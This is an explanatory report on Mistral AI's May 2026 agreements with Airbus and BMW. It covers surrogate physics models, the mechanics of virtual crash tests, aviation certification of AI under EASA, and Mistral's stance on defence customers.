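# Mistral's industrial AI deals with Airbus and BMW (May 2026)

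## What was announced in Paris on 28 May 2026

On 28 May 2026 Mistral AI, a French developer of artificial intelligence (AI) models, announced agreements with two of Europe's largest manufacturers. Airbus will license Mistral's whole range of software for its commercial aircraft, helicopter, defence and space businesses under a five-year contract. BMW will work with Mistral on AI models that learn from the carmaker's archive of virtual crash tests, which are computer simulations that engineers run many times before building a car.

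Mistral presented both deals at its AI Now Summit, the company's first conference, in the Carrousel du Louvre in central Paris. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the audience that AI already served office workers and programmers well but other kinds of engineers were "underserved", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026).

Much of the press also saw the deals as political. Hajdari (2026), in *Airbus and BMW strike deals with France's Mistral*, set them against European unease about relying on American AI suppliers and the reach of American law over data on American-owned computers. These buyers want what is usually called digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or company to control the technology and data it depends on, free of foreign legal or commercial power. Airbus (2026) wrote of "strict security and sovereignty requirements"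 in its announcement. BMW's announcement, Fischer's *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, is about data and engineering and does not use the word "sovereignty".

### Mistral in May 2026

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In 2026 Lample was its chief scientist and Lacroix its chief technology officer. The company had 15 people when it began working with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, in 2023, and 1,000 by the summit.

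Mistral AI announced its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Mistral released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. It is an open-weight model, meaning that people can download the trained weights and run the model on their own machines. The best-known American laboratories do not release the weights of their strongest models, and instead answer customers' requests from data centres that they or their partners run. A manufacturer that has a model's weights can install it on-premises, meaning on computers that the manufacturer owns and controls, so its drawings and test results never have to leave the building.

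Mistral's valuation roughly doubled in fifteen months. A funding round in June 2024 valued it at €5.8 billion, according to *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2025), a notice from Latham & Watkins, a law firm that worked on the financing. In September 2025, Mistral raised another €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including the new money. ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, invested €1.3 billion of that and received about 11% of Mistral, counting shares that could still be issued through options and similar rights (ASML, 2025). Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took an advisory seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee. Mistral also had American shareholders well before Airbus signed. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists the American venture firms Andreessen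 Horowitz and General Catalyst and the American chip designer Nvidia among the other participants, along with the French public investment bank Bpifrance.

### Simulation, and what a neural network adds to it

Engineers can measure how much air resistance a new wing mirror adds to a car by building the mirror and putting the car in a wind tunnel. Long before that, they usually run a numerical simulation, which computes how the air behaves by solving the equations of physics.

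Those equations describe how pressure and speed change over space and time. Nobody can solve them exactly for a shape as complicated as a car, so the engineer divides the space around the car into a mesh of millions of small cells. The engineer then sets the conditions at the edges: air arrives at 120 kilometres an hour, the road slides past underneath, and nothing flows through the bodywork. Conventional software called a solver calculates the pressure and speed in every cell. Because each cell affects its neighbours, the solver has to calculate them all together, often repeating the work for many tiny steps of time. Adding up the forces on the car's surface gives the air resistance.

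Engineers call this computational fluid dynamics (CFD) for flowing air or liquid. They mostly use the finite element method, the basis of virtual crash tests, for solid structures that bend or crumple. In this method, the mesh divides the metal itself.

In *Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (2026), posted the day before the summit, Mistral AI said that simulating one design variant takes hours to weeks of computing and that the process has changed little since 2006. Computer capacity, software licences and scarce specialists all limit the number of runs. According to Mistral, engineers end up comparing a handful of designs when they should be exploring thousands. Mistral sells an alternative, so it has a reason to portray the old method as slow. A carmaker with large computers can already run many simulations, and BMW runs thousands of virtual crash tests every week with conventional solvers.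 But engineers still have to run a new simulation and wait for the result each time they change a design.

A surrogate model is a neural network that learns to predict what the solver would compute. During training, the network receives a shape and its conditions and makes a prediction. The training software compares this with the solver's result and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error, repeating the process over a large number of solved cases. The engineer can then give the network a mirror shape that wasn't in the training data and get a prediction of the pressure and air speed around the whole car. Running a trained model is called inference, and Mistral says it takes seconds here on a single graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs.

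The solver is still needed to produce the training examples. NVIDIA's *One Giant Leap for AI Physics* describes how Cadence, an engineering software company, ran thousands of detailed simulations of a whole aircraft to get the training data for one model. A surrogate is worth training when engineers need a great many new predictions from it, or when the examples already exist. BMW already has more than one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of past crash simulations.

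Physics AI is Mistral's name for its surrogate models and the tools around them. The company recommends the models for most of the quick comparisons made during design, and conventional solvers for verification and unusual cases. It also wants each model to cover an entire family of designs, since a model trained on only one car body would be of little use in designing the next.

Mistral made its name with language models, which are quite different from physics AI. A language model is a neural network that learns from text. It reads and produces tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and suppliers commonly charge by the token. A language model can explain a crash report or write code, but it does not compute the airflow around a mirror, and Mistral states that physics AI is not a language model trained on simulation data. The plan is to combine the two. An engineer would describe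 the goal in words, software built on language models would prepare and launch the work, physics AI would predict the results, and the engineer would check them.

### The other news of the day

The product behind the industrial deals is Mistral for Industrial Engineering, a package of physics models, engineering expertise and robotics for designing and making things. The physics part was very new to Mistral. Emmi AI (2026), a start-up from Linz in Austria with more than 30 researchers and engineers, had announced its sale to Mistral on 19 May, nine days before the summit. Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026), dated 23 May, still describes an agreement to acquire. Emmi had already released AB-UPT, a surrogate model design for CFD problems with more than 100 million mesh cells, in June 2025. Mistral was therefore buying a working line of research, but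 it had had almost no time to build a joint product from it.

The uses under discussion for Airbus range from technical documents and the design of aircraft parts to military cyber investigations. They also include edge AI, which would run on board an aircraft or spacecraft without a link to a data centre. BMW's project is called the Large Industry Model (LIM), its term for an AI model trained on its own engineering and simulation data. *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (Dotson, 2026) reported that Mistral introduced Crashtral, a first named product for this kind of work, on 3 December.

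ASML, already a Mistral shareholder, is also a customer. It has begun working with Mistral on the design of high-performance parts, on surrogate models and on control loops, which let a machine continually correct itself. In a video at the summit, an ASML representative said a tool for diagnosing faults in the company's machines was 120 times faster than the current method, with similar accuracy. No published test supports this claim, and it does not show how well physics AI predicts the results of a simulation.

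The French state-owned electricity company EDF (2026) signed a five-year deal with Mistral. It wants AI tools for engineering, maintenance and the construction of its planned EPR2 reactors, including conversational agents that can search the technical records of the whole French nuclear fleet. The tools will not be used in the control systems of nuclear plants. *Mistral signs Airbus and BMW as it brings AI to manufacturing*, a Bloomberg report by Berthelot and Mackenzie, also mentions Mistral's work with Amazon on the quality of its Alexa+ assistant in languages other than English.

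Two of the announcements were not specific to industry. Mistral renamed its chatbot, Le Chat, as Vibe and turned it into an agent, a program that uses a language model and other software to carry out tasks in many steps. Mistral AI's *Vibe gets to work* (2026) gives managing an inbox, doing research and writing code as examples. Mistral also said it would open a data centre at Les Ulis, south of Paris, in the third quarter of 2026. It plans to use the 10-megawatt site for inference. Mensch linked such projects to the engineering business, arguing that a supplier of AI to companies has to "own the full stack", meaning that it offers models, software, computing power and engineering services together.

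### Which facts rest on whose word

Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), the company's own summary of the day, names three industrial customers: Airbus, BMW and ASML. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* also names EDF and the shipping group CMA CGM as launch customers of Mistral for Industrial Engineering.

EDF confirmed its partnership in its own release that day, which included a statement from Mensch. The release mainly describes a way for staff to question a huge store of technical documents, which is a job for language models. The shipping group CMA CGM's plans are similar. Its *Innovation and Digitalization* describes an agent platform called MAIA, which the group planned to roll out to nearly 80,000 employees from 1 June. VentureBeat reported that CMA CGM also uses Mistral's search and speech software to turn audio into alerts within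 15 seconds. Neither company mentions surrogate models. CMA CGM has also invested in Mistral since the first funding round in 2023, so its business, like ASML's, is weaker evidence of outside demand than an order from a company that hasn't invested in Mistral.

In its post of 27 May, Mistral gave a different list of partners for physics AI, naming ASML, Airbus, the French engine maker Safran and Siemens Energy, but not BMW. A day later it described the BMW project as "multimodal reasoning models on engineering data". Multimodal models handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images. It was therefore unclear from the announcements whether BMW was getting a surrogate model in the strict sense, a language model that could interpret crash results, or some mixture of the two.

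Berthelot and Mackenzie reported that the Airbus contract runs for five years, and AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) attributes the announcement of a five-year partnership to Mistral. Quartz repeated the figure. Neither Airbus's release nor Mistral's summary gives a duration. The figure is fairly reliable because two news agencies with direct access to Mensch that day agree on it, but it doesn't show whether Airbus can leave early or has promised to spend a minimum amount.

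La Tribune's *L'IA physique, le nouveau pari de Mistral* (2026) calls the Airbus agreement "exclusif", which is more doubtful. Airbus did not use the word, and Mistral is very unlikely to have promised to work for no one else in aerospace, because it had named Safran as a partner the day before. The agreement could still give Airbus exclusive rights to a particular tool or use.

Berthelot and Mackenzie noted that the financial terms were undisclosed, and ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) found no contract volumes or deployment timetables for any of the three customers. BMW's release gives no end date for the collaboration, which it calls "a first step" towards using such AI in other parts of vehicle development. Airbus listed "potential areas for collaboration", and work had begun in only some of them.

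## The Airbus contract

Airbus gets licences for everything Mistral sells. It can install the models on its own computers, in "trusted clouds" or "wherever it makes sense for Airbus and its customers", as Airbus put it. The mention of customers suggests that Mistral's models could also go into products Airbus sells to airlines and armed forces.

The agreement also guarantees Airbus access to Mistral's leading researchers and influence over what Mistral develops next. Airbus does not say how much of the researchers' time it gets, or what happens if its wishes conflict with those of another large customer. These rights could still be valuable, because much of what Airbus wants does not exist yet.

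Airbus named one of its trusted clouds seven weeks later, when it signed a multi-year agreement with Scaleway, which is owned by the French telecoms group Iliad. Airbus will move around 70 critical applications there by the end of 2028, and possibly up to 900 over five to six years, according to Marchandon and Lo Nostro (2026), in *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push*. Mistral's models already run on Scaleway's machines. Catherine Jestin, Airbus's head of digital, said this would speed up the company's use of AI.

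Neither company has disclosed the price, the number of licences, the terms for ending the contract early or whether any of it is exclusive. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, confirmed the five-year term in June, when he spoke with Mensch at the Paris Air Forum, an aerospace conference. He said that five years in AI "isn't eternity, but not far", according to *Airbus and Mistral AI* (2026), a translated transcript of their conversation.

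Asked about productivity gains, Faury said, "today, we don't know, and right now, we're spending money". He said Airbus had tried many uses of generative AI since ChatGPT appeared, had spread its efforts too widely, and had probably put in more money than it got back. It now wanted to concentrate on the uses with the most potential. His remarks covered all generative AI at Airbus, of which Mistral's work is only a part, but he also expected some of the projects with Mistral to fail.

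Small teams, which Airbus calls "pizza teams", carry out those projects. Each has three Mistral experts, three Airbus experts and three people from the business concerned. Mensch said that Mistral's staff know little about aerospace but know what AI agents can and cannot do. He expected gains in day-to-day operations within one or two quarters and later gains in design, where a company has to change much more of how it works.

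### Technical documents

Documentation is the most straightforward of the four areas that Airbus listed. Airbus has to write maintenance manuals, production instructions and certification evidence for its aircraft, all from its design and production data. Faury complained that the company reinvents this work for every aircraft, although the process is similar and only the data differ. People also make many errors, which lead to repeated checks and corrections. In June, an Airbus AI specialist quoted in Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* picked out documentation as one of two early applications.

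Airbus has not published a worked example of the job, so this one is invented. Suppose Airbus replaces a hydraulic pump on one of its aircraft with a new type, and mechanics need instructions for changing the new pump.

The software first collects the drawings of the pump and its mounting, the bill of materials (the list of every part), the tightening force for each bolt, and the manual's instructions for the old pump. Mensch said that Mistral's models can work from text, plans, machine logs and bills of materials, and that Mistral connects the models to the customer's databases.

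A language model then drafts instructions in the manual's usual format. The steps are to release the pressure, disconnect certain pipes, undo the bolts, fit a new seal, tighten everything to the stated values and test for leaks. An engineer who knows the pump checks the draft against the drawings and sends back corrections, and the model revises it. A mechanic then tests the instructions on a real aircraft. An authorised person approves the text only after that test, and Airbus then sends it to the airlines. Faury said that people would validate the documents and that Airbus would test them.

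The engineer's check is the critical step, because a draft with the wrong bolt setting reads just as well as a correct one, and mechanics at dozens of airlines could repeat the mistake. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft in the EU, also ties the risk to whether people check the output. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. Qualification means proving that the tool itself is reliable enough for the job. EASA wrote that a company relying on the output in safety-related work without such a check should have to qualify the tool, with more evidence where the risk is greater.

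This limits how much time Airbus can save. If engineers check every value against the original drawings, Airbus avoids having to qualify a language model, which would be difficult, but the engineers still do much of the old work. If they only skim the draft, they save more time but lose the protection that checking provides. EASA also warns that people may trust an AI system too much and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An engineer who has approved many drafts without finding an error is likely to read the next one less carefully.

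In certification documents, the manufacturer must also show which calculation or test proves that the aircraft meets each requirement in the regulations. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) describes this work as heavily manual, with data that is hard to track across huge sets of regulatory documents, and proposes using language models to help. A model could match each requirement to the relevant test report and draft the explanation, which Airbus's specialists would check before the authority did. Reviewers can catch a wrong number by looking it up, but they can easily miss a requirement the model has left out unless someone works through the whole list separately.

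Airbus and Mistral had already worked together for a year or more when Faury spoke. Airbus says work has begun in some of the four areas but does not say which. Faury described faster documentation as a goal the company was still pursuing. Neither company has published figures for hours saved or errors found.

### Engineering and the design of parts

Airbus's second area combines two different uses of AI: simulation, for example to optimise aircraft parts, and help for engineers who have questions during development, testing and certification.

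For example, engineers might need the lightest metal bracket that won't break. A surrogate model, a network trained on past simulations, would use the bracket's shape and the loads on it to predict how far it bends and where the stress is highest. Another program could use these predictions to compare thousands of shapes and keep the lightest ones that seem strong enough. Engineers would then run the best few through a conventional solver and physically test the finished part where the rules require it.

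That final check protects against a weak bracket that the network wrongly predicts to be strong, but not against the loss of a good design that the network wrongly rejects, because nobody looks at rejected designs again. So if the engineers do their checks properly, many of the network's errors will add weight or expense for Airbus without reducing safety.

Mensch argued at the forum that slow simulation keeps AI from helping aircraft design as much as it has helped programming. A coding agent can find out within five to ten minutes whether its program works and then try again, but an agent that designs aircraft parts has to wait much longer for a simulation. Mistral is betting that fast physics models will remove the delay. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the models being accurate enough that the agent learns something true from each attempt.

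The project also depends on Airbus's archives, since Mensch said that Mistral generally needs a customer's historical data to train such models. Airbus began digitising its products and processes about ten years ago, but its best-selling aircraft, the A320, first flew in 1987, so some of the most useful records may be old, incomplete or in awkward formats.

In the second use, an engineer might ask why a part vibrated during a test. A language model would search earlier reports and return an explanation with the relevant passages, which the engineer could read and judge. This use is closer to the documentation work than to simulation, and probably easier to introduce.

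Mistral named Airbus as a physics AI partner in May, but neither company has described a model trained on Airbus data or reported such a model's error. Faury said that Airbus would mostly keep its product ideas to itself, but he said that Mistral had made strong progress on some of them and that physical AI was "just starting".

### AI on board aircraft and spacecraft

Airbus describes onboard AI more cautiously, saying it is "exploring" it. Its example is automatic object recognition. A neural network would identify and locate objects in images from an aircraft's camera, such as a vehicle on the runway ahead, and the crew would get a warning. On a satellite, a similar network could pick out the few images that show a ship and send only those to the ground.

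Other ideas have come up since. The Aviation Week article named pilot assistance alongside documentation as an early application. At the Paris Air Forum, the moderator read out examples from Jestin that included help for helicopter pilots and for communication between pilots and the control tower. Mensch spoke of making aircraft safer on the ground and assisting with flight controls.

This is the hardest of the four areas, partly because there is so little time to check the result. An engineer can spend an afternoon comparing a draft manual with a drawing, but a pilot who gets a warning during landing has only a few seconds to look out of the window. In fog, when the warning would be most useful, the pilot may see nothing. The network also has to run on a small computer with limited power.

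Certification is the other reason. For conventional aircraft software, engineers write down what a system must do, break this into smaller and smaller requirements, write code for each, and test that the code meets the requirement. An inspector can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or trace them back to the requirement. The established standard for aircraft software, DO-178, assumes that developers work this way.

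A neural network learns to recognise vehicles from thousands of example images rather than from rules written by a programmer, and an inspector cannot usefully read its parameters line by line. According to EASA's paper, the behaviour of such a model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. A manufacturer therefore has to show that its images represent the conditions in which the system will operate. If it trained the network mostly on images of dry runways in daylight, good test results on similar images are little evidence that the system will work in snow at dusk.

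EASA also wants evidence on other points. The manufacturer should define the conditions in which the system may be used, test it in abnormal and rare situations, explain its output well enough for the crew, and monitor its performance in service. Crews need training and a practical way to override the system. False alarms also matter, because pilots who get too many will start to ignore the real ones. Since an update can change the model's behaviour, Airbus couldn't simply replace a certified model with Mistral's latest one.

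EASA asks for different amounts of evidence depending partly on what the system leaves to people. Level 0 covers automated analysis that has no link to any decision. Level 1 systems give a person information or advice, such as a runway warning. Level 2 systems can make decisions or act automatically while a person supervises. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

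EASA had no final rules for any of this in the autumn of 2026. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). The public could comment until March 2026, and in September EASA had still not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to individual fields of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, Unmanned Airspace reported.

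The first proposal covers networks that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, and leaves generative AI for later. It would cover a network that recognises vehicles in camera images, but not a language model that follows the conversation with the control tower, although Mistral is best known for language models. In June, EASA published a draft of its concept paper, a guidance document that comes before binding rules. The draft adds Level 3 and more types of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It was open for comment until 12 August.

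Airbus can certify some systems before all these rules are in place, because EASA can set special conditions for a design with a new feature that its normal standards do not cover. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency was working on several AI projects, including special conditions under CS-25, its standards for large aeroplanes. One system, which detects other air traffic, could have received approval early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. A narrow warning system could therefore plausibly reach an Airbus cockpit within the five years of the contract, but software that flies the aircraft autonomously is much less likely to.

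EASA's civil rules do not apply to satellites, and national authorities are responsible for military aircraft. Mistral's models might therefore fly on a satellite or a military drone before they fly on an airliner. The models would be no more reliable in those uses, but different officials would decide how much evidence was enough.

### Military work and cybersecurity

The two military uses that Airbus names are cyber investigation and a coding assistant. Neither involves a weapon.

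After a suspected break-in, an investigator has to work out what the intruder did from computer logs that may contain millions of entries. A language model could produce a timeline of suspicious events with the supporting log entries, which the investigator would check and interpret. Checking the entries should expose false alarms fairly quickly. An intrusion that the model misses is more dangerous, so investigators would still need their other detection tools.

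A coding assistant proposes changes to an existing program in response to a request, and programmers review and test the changes before using them. Airbus plans to keep both tools on highly secure computers on its own premises, because an enemy could use the logs and code of a military system to find its weaknesses. Airbus has not said whether either tool was in use by May. In July, Marchandon and Lo Nostro still described Airbus's military applications as planned.

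In November, Airbus was extending the cooperation to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026). La Lettre filed the story under the name of Stormshield, an Airbus subsidiary that makes firewalls and software for detecting attacks on computers. This suggests that Mistral's models could become part of products Airbus sells, as well as helping its own investigators. The terms are not public.

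Airbus already has a large security business in which it could use Mistral's models. In September, France's defence procurement agency gave it a 25-year contract for gateways between secret and unclassified military networks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Airbus wins 25-year contract to build cyber gateways for France's armed forces*. Nothing links that contract to Mistral so far. Mistral told AFP in May that it would offer companies a cybersecurity product before the end of the year. Mensch has said that new models can find software vulnerabilities and orchestrate attacks, according to Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine. A model that helps Stormshield find flaws in its firewall could also help attackers find them.

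### Mistral's position on defence

Mistral was already a military supplier when it signed with Airbus. France's armed forces ministry awarded it a framework agreement in January 2026, as Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. The agreement lets the forces and related bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models, software and services on French state infrastructure. AMIAD, the ministry's defence AI agency, oversees the agreement. AMIAD also does research with Mistral on robotics and embedded systems, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

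By May, Mistral also had contracts with the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg, and defence brought in 10 to 15% of its revenue. Mensch described two main uses. One is in military headquarters, where AI agents combine reports from many places to help officers decide what to do. The other is inside equipment such as drones, where smaller models could allow more autonomy.

Mensch doesn't think Mistral should decide how armed forces use its technology. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP. He argued that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy to make such decisions than a company, and that soldiers know their job and its dangers. He believes Mistral's responsibility is to choose its customers.

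Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, took a different position when it tried to stop the US government from using its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That led to a legal fight with the Pentagon, although AFP reported in May that tensions had since eased somewhat. There is a good argument for such limits even if one accepts that elected governments should control their armies, because the developer often knows better than the buyer where a model fails. If it believes a model cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, it should at least say so, and perhaps refuse that use, rather than simply leave the decision to the ministry.

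Mensch could reply that a supplier with a veto is itself a danger, since an army cannot depend on a weapon that a company might restrict during a war. But a developer can warn a customer about a model's weaknesses, or decline a contract, without keeping the power to switch the model off later.

Choosing customers carefully is also a limited safeguard. Staff at Google DeepMind have protested against sales of their technology to Israeli and US forces, so people in the industry disagree about which customers are acceptable. Governments can change during a five-year contract. Once a model runs on a ministry's own computers, Mistral may be unable to see what it does there. Mensch told AFP that Mistral always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them", but when a system runs on a military server or a drone, the customer, not Mistral, can shut it down.

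Pope Leo raised a broader objection in the week of the summit, warning against AI in warfare and calling for international regulation. Mensch answered that Europe's adversaries were already using AI and that Europe needed "to have our own capabilities", RTÉ reported. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants Europe alone to give up military AI, but a weaker one to the Pope's proposal, because international rules would be meant to bind the adversaries too. It is unclear, however, whether anyone could verify that a rival's drones obeyed such rules.

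Under the contract, Mistral supplies the model to Airbus, which builds it into a product, and an air force decides how to use it. Neither company has published a list of military uses that the contract rules out.

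## BMW's crash-simulation model

BMW's agreement with Mistral is much narrower than Airbus's. It starts with one engineering task, the virtual crash test, which BMW already runs with conventional solvers. The company ran around 90,000 of these tests for the latest 7 Series alone, according to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026). Each test takes computing time to run and engineers' time to interpret. BMW's public statements are mostly about helping the engineers, though some press coverage has treated the aim as replacing the computing.

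### How a virtual crash test works

An engineer starts with a digital model of the car. A mesh divides every metal panel into small flat elements that join at their corners, and each element has a thickness and a type of steel or aluminium. The model also includes the welds, bolts and glue that hold the panels together, and usually virtual dummies in the seats. The engineer then chooses a speed and an obstacle, such as 56 kilometres an hour and a rigid wall.

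The solver simulates the crash in tiny time steps. At each step, it calculates how far every element has stretched or bent, and therefore how hard the element pulls or pushes on its corners. It then divides the force on each corner by the mass there to get the corner's acceleration, which it uses to calculate the corner's new speed and position. It also checks which parts have touched, so that the bonnet doesn't pass through the engine.

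The steps have to be extremely short. When the bumper hits the wall, the shock travels back through the car at the speed of sound, which is about 5,000 metres per second in steel. Within one step, the solver passes forces only from each element to its neighbours. If the step lasted long enough for the shock to cross more than one element, the calculation couldn't keep up, and small errors would grow until the results were nonsense. The longest safe step is therefore roughly the time that sound needs to cross the smallest element. For steel elements 5 millimetres wide, that is:

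0.005 m ÷ 5,000 m/s = 0.000001 s, or one microsecond

A crash that lasts 120 milliseconds thus takes about 120,000 steps. Today's crash models have six to eight million elements, according to Siemens' *Scalable vehicle crash design*, a page advertising simulation software. At seven million elements, the solver makes about 840 billion element updates per test.

More detailed models need more computation. Halving the width of the elements puts four times as many in each panel and halves the time step, so the simulation takes eight times as much computation. Even a few very small elements around a bolt hole can shorten the time step for the entire car. Engineers can avoid this by making those elements artificially heavy, which slows the sound wave inside them, but too much added mass changes the simulated crash. Extra processors speed up the simulation by dividing up the elements, but they have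 to finish each time step before starting the next. Siemens expects crash models to reach 26 million elements by 2030.

At BMW, a complex simulated crash test can take around 30 hours on roughly 300 processor cores, or 9,000 core-hours. An ordinary office laptop has four to eight cores. If BMW ran just 2,000 tests that size a week, it would need more than 100,000 cores working day and night. Many of its weekly runs are therefore probably smaller, perhaps covering a simpler crash or only part of a car.

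### What the archive holds

BMW's archive of more than one petabyte shows how materials behave, parts deform and impact forces spread through the car, according to an article BMW Group (2026) published on 7 July.

BMW has not described the files, but crash solvers everywhere use much the same kinds. The input file contains the mesh, the materials, the welds, the speed and the obstacle. The far larger output file gives the position of every corner of the mesh and the stress and permanent strain in every element, saved perhaps once per millisecond. Smaller files record the readings of virtual sensors, such as the deceleration of the driver's seat or the force on a dummy's chest. The engineers' reports, which explain what they were trying to achieve, may be in a different system.

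A petabyte is a small amount of storage for BMW's crash simulations. Divided among the 90,000 simulations for the 7 Series, it comes to about 11 gigabytes each, while a run with seven million elements, saved 120 times with ten numbers per element, fills about 34 gigabytes before compression. BMW has developed many other cars too, so it has probably deleted a lot of old runs, compressed them heavily, or kept only a few moments from each crash. The last would matter most for AI, because a model can't easily learn how a beam folds from only its shape before and after.

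BMW and Mistral have to do a lot of work on such an archive before a model can learn from it. They have not published their method, but much of it follows from the kind of data involved. Twenty years of files come from different versions of the software, with different names for the same part, so someone has to convert them to a common form. Each result also needs its exact input and, ideally, the reason for the test. A report that calls version 14 an improvement is useless for training if nobody can tell which run it refers to.

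Some simulation runs are wrong, for example because the solver stopped halfway or an engineer left out a weld and a door came off. Developers should not use these runs to train a model that predicts crashes, but the runs could be very useful for training one that detects anomalies if the faults are labelled. The developers also have to shrink the meshes, since comparing millions of elements with one another is impractical for a neural network. A common solution is to group neighbouring elements.

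During a car's development, engineers run thousands of simulations that differ only slightly, for example in the thickness of one panel. If the model's developers test it on a random tenth of these runs, the training data will contain nearly identical crashes, and the model will score well without having learned much. Withholding every simulation of one car is a much fairer test of whether the model will help with the next car.

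BMW's archive is still a rare asset. In *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*, Razzaq (2026) reported that the data behind Crashtral, the surrogate model Mistral introduced in December, consist of 55,049 simulations of ten public vehicle models. All are head-on crashes into a rigid wall at the same speed. The simulations took about 12 million core-hours, or around 220 each, while one of BMW's complex tests takes about forty times that average. Although processors differ, this suggests that BMW's archive contains crashes simulated in far more detail than those in the public data, as well as many more kinds of crash.

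### What BMW means by a Large Industry Model

Fischer wrote that a Large Industry Model, unlike a general-purpose AI system, has knowledge of the field built in because it is trained on BMW's own engineering and simulation data.

An engineer can already give a general language model a crash report and ask for an explanation, but the model can draw only on the report and what it learned from public text. A model trained on BMW's past crash simulations might recognise a pattern of damage that the report's writer overlooked. However, BMW has to pay for the training, repeat some of it as its cars change, and find a way to trace an answer back to the simulations that support it.

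BMW's definition covers the training data but not the model's inputs or outputs, so it could describe either a language model that explains crashes or a surrogate that predicts them. The "multimodal reasoning models" Mistral AI announced in May sound much more like the language model. A reasoning model is usually a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

BMW's July article also suggests this, giving three examples of what the model can identify: where structures absorb energy, how materials behave under stress, and which anomalies deserve a closer look.

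A two-tonne car at 56 kilometres an hour has about 240 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and the front of the car should absorb most of it by crumpling before the passenger compartment starts to deform. Long beams behind the bumper absorb much of this energy if they fold up like an accordion. If a beam bends sideways instead, it absorbs far less, and other parts of the car have to absorb the rest. Engineers therefore compare how much energy each part absorbs from one version of the car to the next.

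An anomaly might be a weld that tears after holding in every earlier version, or a simulation error such as two parts passing through each other. Finding anomalies among thousands of parts is tedious, and BMW produces thousands of new simulations every week, so engineers almost certainly miss some. An AI model that only pointed engineers to possible anomalies could be useful even if it were often wrong, as long as they could dismiss the false alarms quickly.

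All of this starts with a simulation that the solver has already finished.

### One question to Crash Intelligence

BMW demonstrated the idea with an assistant called Crash Intelligence. According to Tarmac Life's *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash*, engineers ask it questions in ordinary language instead of searching several databases, and it finds the relevant simulation data, summarises them and adds context from earlier tests. The case below is invented. BMW has not explained how the assistant works internally, so the intermediate steps follow the usual design of such assistants.

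An engineer notices that a frontal crash pushes the footwell 62 millimetres towards the driver in the newest version of a car, up from 42 in the previous version. The engineer types, "Why has the footwell moved further in since the last version?"

A language model first turns the question into a search for two simulations with the same obstacle and speed. This step is easy to get wrong. If the assistant picks an older run at a lower speed, the rest of its answer will be useless, even if it sounds sensible. It should therefore show the engineer which runs it chose.

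Ordinary software then calculates from the results that the left front beam absorbed 61 kilojoules in the old version and only 48 in the new one. Comparing the two input files shows that somebody moved a bracket 30 millimetres back along that beam. The assistant also searches the archive for similar cases and finds an older car in which a bracket in that position made the beam bend sideways. Engineers had fixed the problem by cutting a small notch in the beam to make it fold.

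The language model combines this information and replies that the bracket has probably stiffened the beam in the wrong place, with links to the simulations and the old report. The engineer opens the animation and sees that the beam does bend.

That confirms what happened but not why. Colleagues may have changed seven other parts in the same week, and any of those changes could be responsible. To test the explanation, the engineer moves the bracket back, leaves everything else alone and reruns the simulation. If the footwell now moves 42 millimetres, the explanation was right. The assistant has saved the engineer perhaps an afternoon of searching, but the check can still take 30 hours.

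Tarmac Life noted that engineers remain responsible for interpreting and validating the results, and BMW Group calls the AI a copilot rather than a replacement for them.

### Does BMW also want to predict crashes?

With a surrogate model, the engineer could move the bracket and see a predicted crash within seconds instead of waiting 30 hours. The engineer could then try fifty other positions and send only the best few to the solver. This would reduce the number of simulations BMW needs, whereas the analysis model makes each finished simulation more useful.

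The assistant's errors are easier to catch than a surrogate's. If the assistant gives the energy in a beam as 48 kilojoules, the engineer can look up the figure in the solver's results. The engineer can't check a surrogate's prediction for a new design this way until the solver has run that design.

Crashes are also harder to predict than airflow. *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model—Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) attributes this to complicated contact between parts, the behaviour of the materials and sudden jumps from one state to another. For example, a tiny change in the front beam's thickness may determine whether it folds or bends, and a network that averages the two outcomes will predict a shape that no real beam would take.

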